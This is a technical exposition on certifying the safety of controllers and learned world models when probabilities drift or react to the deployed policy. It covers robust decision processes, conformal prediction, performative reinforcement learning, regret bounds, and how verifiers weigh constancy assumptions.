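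### A ball around the training distribution

An engineer who moves a robot from a simulator to a laboratory may not know how its behaviour will change from step to step, but may be willing to assume a bound on the overall difference. The usual way to express this bound is a ball, the set of all distributions within a stated distance of the training distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the ball has radius $\varepsilon$ in this distance, the probability of harm under any distribution in the ball is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than under the training distribution.

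*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a ball with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to give a guarantee about the next one. Partway through a run, a trained model predicts the rest of it, and a monitor computes the margin by which the predicted run meets the requirement. For an aircraft that must stay above 60 feet, the margin is its lowest predicted height minus 60. On separate calibration runs, the engineer records how far the prediction overstated the true margin. The monitor subtracts a large past error from the current predicted margin, and if the result is positive, the run meets the requirement with the stated probability.

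With 2,000 calibration runs and an allowed failure probability of 0.2, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 1,601st smallest error. If the deployment distribution can differ from the training distribution by up to 0.142 in total variation, a corrected version has to use the 1,885th. In a simulation of an F-16 whose height measurements were noisier in deployment than in training, only the corrected version reached the intended 80% coverage.

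The guarantee is empty unless the radius is smaller than the allowed failure probability. If a requirement may fail once in a thousand runs, the radius must be below 0.001. This is hard to achieve because small differences at each step add up over a run. Raising the riveting machine's fault probability from 0.02 to 0.03 changes the distribution of a single use by 0.01, but that of a 100-use run by about 0.26. The distribution of prediction errors can shift less than the distribution of whole runs, and Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift in prediction errors directly in their experiments.

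Total variation also ignores how far outcomes move. A gust that pushes a drone one centimetre off course counts as much as one that pushes it ten metres. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022) instead use a Wasserstein ball around a nominal noise distribution. They divide the continuous space into regions, work out which transition probabilities between regions the ball allows, and solve the resulting robust decision process to bound the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. They assume the noise has the same unknown distribution at every step. Because their sets are rectangular and the calculation works backwards, the bound also holds if the distribution changes over time but stays inside the ball.

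Distributionally robust decision processes place the ball over distributions of transition laws rather than over the laws themselves. Nature chooses a distribution from the ball, and a new law is drawn from it at every step. Grand-Clément shows that, for discounted rewards and sets that are rectangular across states, only the average of the drawn laws matters, so the problem is equivalent to an ordinary robust decision process whose law stays fixed.

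### Intervals that forget

Rather than assume a limit, an engineer can use a learning rule that gives up old beliefs when new data contradict them. The Bayesian intervals of Suilen, Parker and colleagues, called linearly updating intervals, work this way. If a transition has the prior interval $[\underline P,\overline P]$ and strengths from $\underline n$ to $\overline n$, then after $k$ occurrences in $N$ new samples the ends become

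$$\frac{n\underline P+k}{n+N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n\overline P+k}{n+N}.$$

The rule normally uses the larger strength, $n=\overline n$. If a new frequency lies outside its prior interval, the rule uses the smaller strength for the affected ends, so the new data count for more.

Suppose a machine can succeed, jam or misfeed, and the prior interval for a jam is [0.10, 0.20], with strengths from 100 to 1,000. It then jams in 30 of 100 uses, while the other frequencies stay within their intervals. The interval for a jam widens to [0.12, 0.25]. With only two next states, the published formulas use the smaller strength for both ends, so the interval moves towards the new data without widening.

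The strengths grow with every sample, so even the smaller one is large after a long record. If the fault probability is 0.1 for 10,000 uses and then rises to 0.3, the next 100 uses raise the estimate only to about 0.102. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. With a cap of 100, the same 100 uses raise the estimate to 0.20, and the next 100 raise it to 0.25.

They tested this on a chain of 30 states in which the controller tries to reach the far end as quickly as possible. One action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, another has these probabilities reversed, and a third has even odds. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. Only the linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the change, and they recovered faster with a lower cap. The experiment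 compared them with single estimates and the intervals of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but not with PAC intervals.

Recovery also depended on exploration. The learner sometimes chose actions at random, because a controller that always takes the action it estimates to be best may never detect that another has improved.

The experiment measured how well the policies performed, not whether the intervals contained the true probabilities. The method gives no PAC guarantee, and capping the strength can make the intervals far too narrow. With a cap of 100 and batches of 100 uses, each update halves the interval's width. After ten batches the width is about a thousandth of what it was, but the centre still depends mostly on the last few hundred uses. Even if the true fault probability stays at 0.3, the centre varies around it with a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the interval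 almost never contains it. A verifier who used these intervals in the backward calculation would get a false assurance.

### Where does the drift limit come from?

All the guarantees above require the engineer to supply a rate, a budget, a count or a radius. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes in its review of the theory that methods for sudden switches need the number of switches in advance, and methods for gradual drift need an upper limit on the variation. If the engineer can't get these numbers from the log, the verifier seems to have replaced one unproven constant with another.

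Without a further assumption, the log isn't enough to guarantee a usefully narrow interval for the next fault probability, because no record can distinguish a machine whose fault probability stays at 0.2 from one whose fault probability is about to jump to 0.8. A 99% interval that is valid for every possible drift must therefore contain each of these values with probability at least 0.99, and both with probability at least 0.98, even for the machine that never changes. The same argument works for any other pair of values.

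Measuring past drift helps only a little. If an engineer compares two successive windows of 640 uses, each frequency has a margin of 0.064, so the measured change can be wrong by 0.13. Over 640 uses, that is an error of 0.0002 per use, twice the limit of 0.0001 that the engineer wants to confirm. Windows of 5,000 uses reduce the error to about 0.00001 per use, but they measure only the average trend. A probability that rises quickly and falls back within each window would show no trend. And a limit on past drift applies to the future only if the drift doesn't speed up, which is another assumption of constancy, this time about the rate of change.

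Good learning doesn't require knowing the size of the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a method that adapts to the data without estimating the drift and has almost the same error as one given its size in advance. Cheung and colleagues give a version of their algorithm that doesn't need the budgets and has a loss of the same order, growing with the number of steps as $T^{3/4}$.

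These results are progress for controllers, but they don't give a verifier a certificate. The error bound depends on the unknown drift, so the engineer knows that the method does nearly as well as possible but not how large its error could be. Cheung and colleagues' guarantee also concerns regret, the total reward lost compared with the best long-run policy for the law in force at each step, and the average loss can be small even if a serious accident occurs.

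A stronger reply is that the drift limit can come from outside the log. A bearing's wear rate may follow from its material and load, and a workshop's heating system may limit how fast the temperature can change. Such knowledge may be wrong, but assuming that drift stays within a small positive limit is always weaker than assuming no drift, so a verifier who would have accepted constant probabilities has no reason to reject the limit for being unproven.

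The engineer can also leave the drift rate unspecified and report how much drift the certificate tolerates. Suppose the machine faulted in 20% of its last 1,000 uses, and the safety rule allows a fault probability of at most 0.30 during the next 500. The sampling margin is 0.051, which leaves 0.049 for drift. The drift error within the window and the drift over the next 500 uses add up to about $1{,}000\,\delta$, so the certificate holds for drift up to about 0.00005 per use. Zhao and colleagues similarly write that their radius is often not exactly known, and they treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more robust, as engineers do in robust control. In their experiments they estimated it from deployment runs, which an engineer doesn't have before deployment.

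Someone who knows the machine can judge whether a drift of 0.05 per 1,000 uses is plausible, which is easier than judging whether its fault probability is exactly constant. A monitor can then check for faster drift, but will raise an alarm only after some of the extra faults have occurred.

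## What if the world responds to the system being verified?

The drift limits so far describe a world that changes independently of the system. But people, competitors and other learning systems also change in response to what the system does, so the transition law depends on the policy the engineer deploys.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The car either slows down early or keeps its speed, and the pedestrian can't yet see which when deciding whether to step out. The encounter is dangerous if the pedestrian steps out and the car keeps its speed. In 1,000 test crossings the car never slows down, and pedestrians step out in 10% of them, so the 99% interval for the probability of stepping out is about [0.05, 0.15]. The developer then deploys a gentler policy, which slows down at a random half of all crossings. If the test interval still held,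 the probability of danger would be at most $0.5\times0.15=0.075$. But once pedestrians learn that these cars often slow down, they step out at 40% of crossings. The probability of danger is then $0.5\times0.4=0.20$, twice what it was under the old policy.

Recording the speed kept the riveting machine's certificate valid under a new operator, but recording the car's actions doesn't help here, because the probability that a pedestrian steps out changes even for the same state and action. The engineer could restore a constant law by adding the pedestrians' expectations to the state, but no sensor measures those. The test data also come only from people who expected the car to keep going, so for everyone else the justified interval for that probability is [0, 1].

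### Reactions inside the credal set and outside it

History-dependent probabilities cover any reaction that stays within the credal set. This includes reactions to the policy itself, because nature knows the controller's policy before choosing its own in the game that Wang and colleagues define. If the verifier had allowed any probability of stepping out up to 0.7, the bound on danger would have been 0.35, which is high enough to cover the pedestrians' new behaviour.

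The test interval failed because nobody was yet reacting to the gentler policy when the engineer collected the data. As with the riveting machine and its mechanic, more data would only have narrowed the interval, and history-dependent probabilities wouldn't have widened it.

Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent nature for settings with strategic opponents. Their example is a program that bids for online advertising. It learns in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is a safe strategy. The developer then deploys it in first-price auctions, where that strategy is no longer safe and competitors may adjust their bids in response to the program's past bids. Modelling how every competitor learns would be very complicated, so they suggest the robust model as a tractable approximation. A verifier would still need credal sets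 wide enough to cover the competitors' behaviour in first-price auctions, and records of second-price auctions don't supply them.

### What nature can see

A reaction depends on what the other party can observe. In the example by Suilen and colleagues in which the expected reward falls from 75 to 55 when nature sees the current action, the controller chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads to the worse of two outcomes with probability $x$, and $b$ leads to the better one with the same probability $x$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Payoffs of 50 and 100 reproduce the survey's values. If nature sees the action before it picks $x$, it picks 0.9 after $a$ and 0.1 after $b$, and the controller gets

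$$0.9\times50+0.1\times100=55.$$

If nature can't see the action, the controller can toss a fair coin between $a$ and $b$. The two outcomes are then equally likely for any $x$, which guarantees 75.

The controller must flip that coin to get the higher guarantee. A controller that always plays $a$ gets only 55 in the worst case, even if nature can't see the action, because nature can work it out from the policy. Wang and colleagues note that randomising is sometimes unacceptable, for instance when doctors choose between treatments. A verifier checking a deterministic policy therefore gains nothing here from assuming that nature can't see the current action.

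Memory matters in a similar way. In another example by Wang and colleagues, the process first passes through one of two states with equal probability. The controller then repeatedly chooses between two actions, and nature picks which one leads to a reward of 1 and which to −1. The controller may not randomise, but it can base its choice of action on the first state from then on. If nature has forgotten that state, it can't predict the actions, and the controller's expected total is 0. If nature remembers the state, it can make the controller lose every time, and the guarantee is about −3.8 with a discount factor of 0.9.

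Wang and colleagues analyse 36 combinations of what the controller and nature can remember, whether the controller may randomise, and the shape of the credal sets. For discounted rewards, the usual backward calculation gives the controller's best guarantee in 31 of these cases. In the other five, the controller can use the history or the current time in a way that nature can't, so it may do better than the calculation indicates. The calculation is always exact against a history-dependent nature. The semantics that suits a responsive world is therefore also the easiest to compute with, provided the sets are rectangular across states.

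A controller that learns may also lose its guarantee if the world reacts to it. For a world with a constant law, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores for $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and then commits to whatever looks best. With $\gamma=0.9999$, that is 100 steps. A competitor with a memory could behave one way for those 100 steps and another way afterwards.

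### Laws that depend on the policy

A modeller can treat the law as a function of what the developer deploys, rather than allow every reaction within a set. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) does this for predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The distribution changes when the developer changes $\theta$, but the map $\mathcal{D}$ stays constant, so deploying the same model at two times must produce the same distribution. This requirement separates a response from drift, which can come from any source.

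Perdomo and colleagues' motivating case is a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. One of their numerical examples fits this case. Suppose the bank predicts a default probability of $0.5+\theta$ for a riskier group of borrowers, and the true probability then becomes $0.7+0.2\theta$. For a safer group, it predicts $0.5-\theta$ and the true probability becomes $0.3-0.2\theta$. Starting from $\theta=0$, the bank observes a default rate of 0.70 in the riskier group and updates its prediction to match. The rate rises with each retraining, to 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches 0.75. At 0.75, the prediction matches the default rate it causes, so retraining changes nothing. They call such a model performatively stable.

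A performatively optimal model has the smallest loss on the data it produces. In this example, with squared error as the loss, it predicts 0.83 for the riskier group, whose default rate is then about 0.77. Overstating the risk lowers the loss because a higher prediction pushes more of these borrowers into default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. So neither stability nor optimality guarantees that a model is safe.

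Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Its gradient must change smoothly with the parameters and the data. Finally, the world must not be too sensitive to the model:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{c}{\beta},$$

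where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $c$ measures the curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes. If any of these conditions fails, there are cases in which retraining goes on forever. For instance, if the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even when all three conditions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop when the updates become small.

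*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to decision processes. Deploying policy $\pi$ produces a process with transition law $P_\pi$ and reward function $r_\pi$. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the process it produces.

At the crossing, suppose the probability that a pedestrian steps out rises steadily from 0.1 if the car never slows down to 0.7 if it always does. Slowing down costs the developer 1, and a dangerous encounter costs 4. If the car never slows down, each crossing has an expected cost of $0.1\times4=0.4$, which is less than 1, so the developer has no reason to change the policy. If the car always slows down, the developer has no reason to change either, because keeping its speed would have an expected cost of $0.7\times4=2.8$, which is more than 1. Both policies are therefore stable, but the probability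 of danger is 0.1 if the car never slows down and 0 if it always does.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation converges if the transition law and rewards respond smoothly to the policy and the developer adds a large enough penalty, which favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. The penalty may have to be so large that rewards barely affect the resulting policy. For example, with 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that don't respond to the policy and a sensitivity of 0.01 for the transition law, the formula requires a penalty weight of about 1.9 million, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if rewards are at most 1 per step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty.

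Later work tries to overcome these limits. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the sensitivity assumptions strong and studies mixtures of policies without relying on those assumptions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods all aim for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that finds the optimal one. Both papers are about reward, so a verifier would still have to bound harm separately.

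### What a certificate would have to cover

Let $\mathcal{T}(\pi)$ be the set of laws that the world may follow once the developer has deployed $\pi$. To certify that the probability of harm is at most $b$, the verifier needs

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{T}(\pi)}\Pr\nolimits_{P}^{\pi}(\text{harm})\le b$$

for the policy that the developer will actually deploy. If the developer plans to keep updating the policy, this must hold for every policy along the way. Data collected under an earlier policy $\pi_0$ provide direct evidence only about $\mathcal{T}(\pi_0)$. Mandal and colleagues make the same point about learning: after each update, the developer can observe the new process only through the policy now in use.

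If the developer stops at a performatively stable policy and the world has finished adjusting to it, data from recent use come from the same distribution as future data. The verifier can then use ordinary intervals, but these give no guarantee while the world is still adjusting or after another update.

To certify a policy before deploying it, the verifier needs a limit on how strongly the world responds. At the crossing, suppose the probability of stepping out changes by at most 0.6 times the change in the share of crossings at which the car slows down. For the policy that slows down half the time, the upper limit on that probability rises from 0.15 to $0.15+0.5\times0.6=0.45$. The bound on danger becomes 0.225, which covers the true value of 0.20.

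This sensitivity limit plays the same role as the drift limit for a machine that wears, and is just as hard to get from data. Testing two policies shows only the average response between them. Pedestrians might ignore small changes in the car's behaviour and then respond sharply once the car slows down often enough for them to rely on it.

### Carrying a guarantee from one policy to the next

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) turns a sensitivity limit into a planning method for a car among pedestrians. The car predicts each pedestrian's path and plans to stay outside a safety radius around it. Conformal prediction uses many runs of the current policy to compute a radius $q$ that is large enough for that policy with the required probability. A smaller radius lets the car take a shorter route, but the new route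 changes how pedestrians move, so the radius computed under the old policy may no longer be large enough.

The method therefore adds a margin for the pedestrians' response. Suppose that changing the radius by one metre alters the car's plan enough to move pedestrians by at most $\kappa$ metres. If the current radius is $r$ and the new one is $r'<r$, the new radius must satisfy

$$r'\ge q+\kappa(r-r').$$

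The smallest solution is $r'=(q+\kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. In an experiment with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, $q$ was about 1.31 based on the data, and $\kappa$ was 0.6, so the next radius was about 3.82 metres. After four more updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

The car simulation shows what happens without the margin. The target was to keep 90% of pedestrian paths within the radius. The full method met this target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the engineer kept the initial $q$, with a radius of about 0.54, almost no paths stayed within it. Recalculating $q$ after every update without the margin also brought the share close to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the policy stopped changing.

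The quadcopter experiment is a weaker test. None of the methods it compared had any collisions, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions among similar aircraft and hardly changed their behaviour in response to the new policies. The convergence theorem requires $\kappa<1/3$, so it doesn't explain why the radius settled with $\kappa=0.6$. The safety guarantee for each update doesn't need that condition.

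This guarantee requires a valid upper bound on the pedestrians' sensitivity. The method can run with an estimate from data, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate. In the experiments, each update also allowed a 5% chance that the calibration data was unrepresentative. Over 20 updates these allowances add up to 100%, so the guarantee doesn't cover all 20 policies being safe together.

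The pedestrians follow a constant rule. Their next position depends on their current position, the car's position and action, and random intentions whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy. If the car drives differently, the pedestrians' paths change but the rule doesn't. The method therefore covers people who step back from an approaching car, but not people who learn over several months that this make of car always gives way, because that learning changes the rule.

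Other methods offer different kinds of guarantee. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which the other agents' behaviour no longer shifts. In its review of the field, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold after each policy update from guarantees about convergence to a fixed point or about the long-run average. These differences matter if early failures cause harm. For example, if a method fails in each of its first 100 runs and then never fails again, its failure rate over 10,000 runs is only 1%.

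### Learning against a nature that reacts

All these methods need the world's response to be predictable or limited in size. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) assumes less. In its framework, a hypothesis $M$ assigns to each decision $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over what may happen next. After each decision, the outcome is drawn from a distribution that can be any member of $M(a)$ and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner is given only a class of hypotheses that contains the true one.

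One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its movements and the objects it handles, but people's behaviour has to be described with a set of distributions, and it may depend on how the robot has treated them before. A hypothesis can combine both kinds of knowledge. A decision can also be a whole policy for one episode, in which case the observation is the resulting sequence of states. The hypothesis then assigns a set of possible outcomes to each policy, much like $\mathcal{T}(\pi)$.

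*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why such partial hypotheses are useful when the world contains other learners. Ordinary learning theory often assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. That is implausible if the world includes agents that are as capable as the learner or can predict its actions. A hypothesis that only states limits on their behaviour can still be true.

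Appel and Kosoy measure success by regret, which compares the learner's reward with the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. For $T$ rounds with rewards $r_t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{regret}=T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The learner has to keep its regret small however nature behaves within $M$. Regret is measured against what a true hypothesis guarantees rather than against the best policy in hindsight, because in some robust decision processes regret against that policy grows exponentially with episode length. If several hypotheses are true, the bound holds for each, so the learner competes with the one that guarantees the most.

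The learner bases its decisions on forecasts, which in Appel and Kosoy's algorithm come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the forecasts keep falling outside that hypothesis's set. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. The bettor for the true hypothesis therefore can't profit forever, so the forecasts must end up mostly inside or close to that hypothesis's set.

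A forecast can lie within the set and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some decision, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market's forecast stays at 0.9. The market therefore includes another bettor who profits when the forecast overestimates the reward. For a finite list of hypotheses, the forecasting error grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses, and the total overestimate grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

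For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}$$

after $T$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Average regret per episode therefore goes to zero, but it can take a long time. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives an average of about 0.63 after a million episodes and 0.063 after a hundred million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

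The learner can succeed without identifying the true credal sets, which a log of a changing process doesn't reveal. Kosoy and Pathak explain this by considering a case where nature uses only some of the distributions it is allowed. The learner can't discover the unused ones and doesn't need to, because they haven't affected its reward. A verifier, however, needs to know about them because nature may use them later.

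### How hard the computation is

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method can achieve the same $\sqrt T$ growth. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case. The learner picks a point $x$ from a ball (a disc, a solid sphere, or the higher-dimensional equivalent), and the outcome $y$ is a point in another ball. The reward is linear, and the hypothesis constrains nature through linear equations relating $x$ to the average outcome. The solutions of these equations also can't merely touch the edge of the outcome ball.

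In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it considers possible. It plays the decision with the best worst case according to this ellipsoid many times in a row and averages the results. If the average falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a logarithmic number can occur. This version has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The full version stops playing a decision as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces regret to order $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

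Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the outcome ball with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) or letting the learner choose from a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). The simplex result is unwelcome for world models because the probabilities of a finite number of next states form a simplex. In both cases, even finding the best decision for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard. If the learner has only a short list of decisions, however, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards is fast and has regret of order $\sqrt T$.

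### Why low regret isn't a safety bound

Suppose a reward of 0 means harm and a reward of 1 means no harm. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is low, but if the benchmark is 1, it allows 1,000 harmful rounds, or a 0.1% chance that all million are harmful. If the best guarantee under the true hypothesis is 0.6, a learner with zero regret may cause harm in 40% of rounds.

Low regret may even require taking risks. Kosoy and Pathak's learner follows the principle of optimism under uncertainty, so it tries decisions because they might turn out well. A verifier would normally want evidence that a decision is safe before the system tries it.

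If the verifier already knows the true hypothesis, none of this learning is necessary. For each decision $a$, the highest probability of harm over the distributions in $M(a)$ is a valid bound in every round, however nature reacts. This holds only if the map from decisions to sets stays constant. People may change their behaviour as often as they like within the sets, but if they discover a new behaviour outside them, both this bound and the regret guarantee fail.

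Irreversible accidents are a problem even if the map is constant. Suppose an accident destroys the robot, so that every later reward is 0 whatever it decides. The hypothesis must cover what happens after every history, including those with an accident, so each of its sets must contain an outcome with reward 0. The benchmark is then 0, and a robot that destroys itself in the first round has zero regret.

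## How should a verifier weigh tighter bounds against false assurance?

A verifier who assumes constant probabilities may certify a dangerous system, but without that assumption the verifier may reject a safe one. The severity of each mistake depends on the system, and the verifier can often roughly quantify both.

### Why constancy is worth assuming

Suppose a delivery robot tests its brakes ten times every morning and stays in the depot if they fail any test. Its route has one crossing, where a pedestrian steps out with probability at most 0.4. Harm occurs if a pedestrian steps out and the brakes then fail. The verifier knows only that each use of the brakes fails independently with a probability $b$ between 0 and 0.5.

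If $b$ is constant, the probability that the robot passes its tests and then causes harm is at most

$$0.4\times\max_b\,b(1-b)^{10}\approx0.014,$$

which it reaches at $b=1/11$. Worse brakes would probably have failed in the depot. If $b$ can change between uses, nature sets it to 0 in the depot and 0.5 at the crossing. The bound is then $0.4\times0.5=0.20$, and a thousand tests wouldn't lower it.

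The best argument for assuming constancy is that tests and records are useful only if past behaviour limits future behaviour in some way, and many mechanisms do behave much the same from one use to the next. Refusing to rely on this can also be dangerous. If the robot would replace a van that causes harm with probability 0.03, a verifier who rejects the robot because of the 0.20 bound may leave the street less safe.

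Assuming that unknown parameters are constant also lets a system become less cautious as it learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) designs shields, which are programs that override a controller's action when they can't prove it safe. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield assumes the weakest braking that its current bounds on the constants allow, and tightens those bounds as measurements come in. Suppose a train travels at 30 metres per second and can command braking of 1 metre per second squared. With $\theta\ge0.5$ and $\varphi\le0.1$, the shield has to allow 1,125 metres for stopping. Once measurements show that $\theta\ge0.9$ and $\varphi\le0.05$, it has to allow only 529 metres.

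### Why the error is hard to see

Suppose rain makes the rails slippery and $\theta$ falls to 0.6. The train now needs 818 metres to stop, but the shield still lets it wait until 529 metres to begin braking. The inference rules replace a bound only when the new one is tighter. This is sensible for a constant, but dangerous when the quantity changes, because the rules can keep a bound that no longer holds.

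The robot has the same problem if it tests its brakes in a dry depot and then drives in the rain. With a hundred tests instead of ten, the bound for constant $b$ falls to about 0.0015, but the extra tests don't make the robot safer in the rain. If wet brakes fail with probability 0.2, the true probability of harm on a rainy morning can still be 0.08.

The main argument against assuming constancy is that when the assumption fails, the stated bound and confidence level stay the same, and more data from the old conditions can make them look even stronger. The false assurance may go unnoticed until there is an accident, whereas too much caution is easier to notice because the robot stays in the depot.

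### Putting a number on the doubt

Suppose a verifier has a failure bound of 0.01 for fixed probabilities and 0.08 for history-dependent ones, and believes there is a 0.05 chance that constancy fails. Let $q$ be the chance that the probabilities also leave their credal sets, in which case neither bound applies. The overall probability of failure is then at most

$$0.95\times0.01+(0.05-q)\times0.08+q.$$

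If the credal sets are certain to hold, $q=0$ and the overall bound is 0.0135. If nothing is known once constancy fails, the verifier has to set $q=0.05$, and the bound rises to 0.0595. More than four fifths of that bound comes from doubt about the constancy assumption. Proving a failure bound of zero for fixed probabilities would lower the overall bound only to 0.05, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.035.

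The verifier should therefore find out what would still hold if constancy failed before spending more effort on the calculation for fixed probabilities. Reducing $q$ from 0.05 to 0.01, for example by widening the credal sets to include rain, lowers the overall bound to about 0.023, provided the wider sets don't raise the 0.08.

The doubt also grows with time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that if a world model has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.905. To keep the total doubt at 1% over the same 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in 100,000.

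A single overall bound doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose 1,000 robots share a certificate, and if constancy fails for one of them, it fails for all. With an overall bound of 0.0595, the expected number of robots that cause harm is at most about 60. But that average combines a 95% chance that about 10 are expected to cause harm with a 5% chance that all 1,000 might.

A verifier can't get the 0.05 from the log that produced the intervals. One other source is the history of similar certificates. If 459 earlier deployments had all kept their probabilities constant, a verifier could say with 99% confidence that the probabilities change in at most 1% of such deployments. As with a guarantee based on sampled environments, this assumes that the next deployment is a random draw from the same population. A verifier with no such history can report the overall bound for several levels of doubt.

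Selection adds another source of error. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a procedure issues a false certificate from the probability that an issued certificate is false. If the first is at most 0.1 but the procedure certifies only a fifth of the time, the second can be as high as $0.1/0.2=0.5$. For some of the paper's tasks, the procedure could not select data that met the safety requirement. It rarely issued certificates for those tasks, so its rate of false certification stayed well within the limit, but anyone holding one of those certificates would have had little reason to trust it. A developer should therefore also report how often the procedure issues a certificate.

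### What happened when the dynamics changed

Experiments show that a planner can perform much worse if its learned world model isn't updated after the dynamics change. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained neural models on 3,000 episodes of each of four simulated control tasks, then tested eight changes to how actions or contacts moved the objects. A planner that kept using the old model had an average score of 0.267 out of 1. When the model continued learning for 500 episodes under the new dynamics, the average best score reached 0.678 and prediction error fell by 83%. In the paper's illustrated examples, the old model predicted a higher score for the plan that did worse, so the planner had no internal sign of the error.

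The relearned model depended on the new dynamics lasting. In a separate comparison, a version that kept what it had learned between episodes had a best score of 0.729, against 0.289 for one that discarded it after each episode. Each test had a single permanent change, so the results don't show how the method would perform under repeated changes.

A planner can fail without an unusually large prediction error, so a monitor that watches this error may miss the failure. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), even mild changes to the appearance of a scene sharply reduced most models' planning success. Yet in one task, prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even far from the training data. The changes were mostly in what the model saw, not in the transition law.

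*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested a controller that ignores its world model when a reliability check fails. It trained the controller on two standard balancing tasks and evaluated it with heavier and longer poles and pendulums. On the pendulum task, the check rejected the model in all ten runs, and forcing the controller to use the model during development had lowered the return by 34 to 54 points. The lower return supports having a fallback, but the rejections aren't evidence that the check can detect change, because a fixed rule switches the model off for any task with more than two actions, and the pendulum task has five. Where the check does measure prediction error, it does so early in training and is then frozen, so it can't respond to a heavier pole later.

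A shield can also try to infer the new dynamics while it runs. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and other hidden parameters drawn from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Their shield estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions and blocks actions whose predicted outcome is too close to danger. Combined with a training method that penalises risky actions, it had few violations and high rewards across the tests. Several methods without such adaptation sacrificed reward for safety, and others were erratic.

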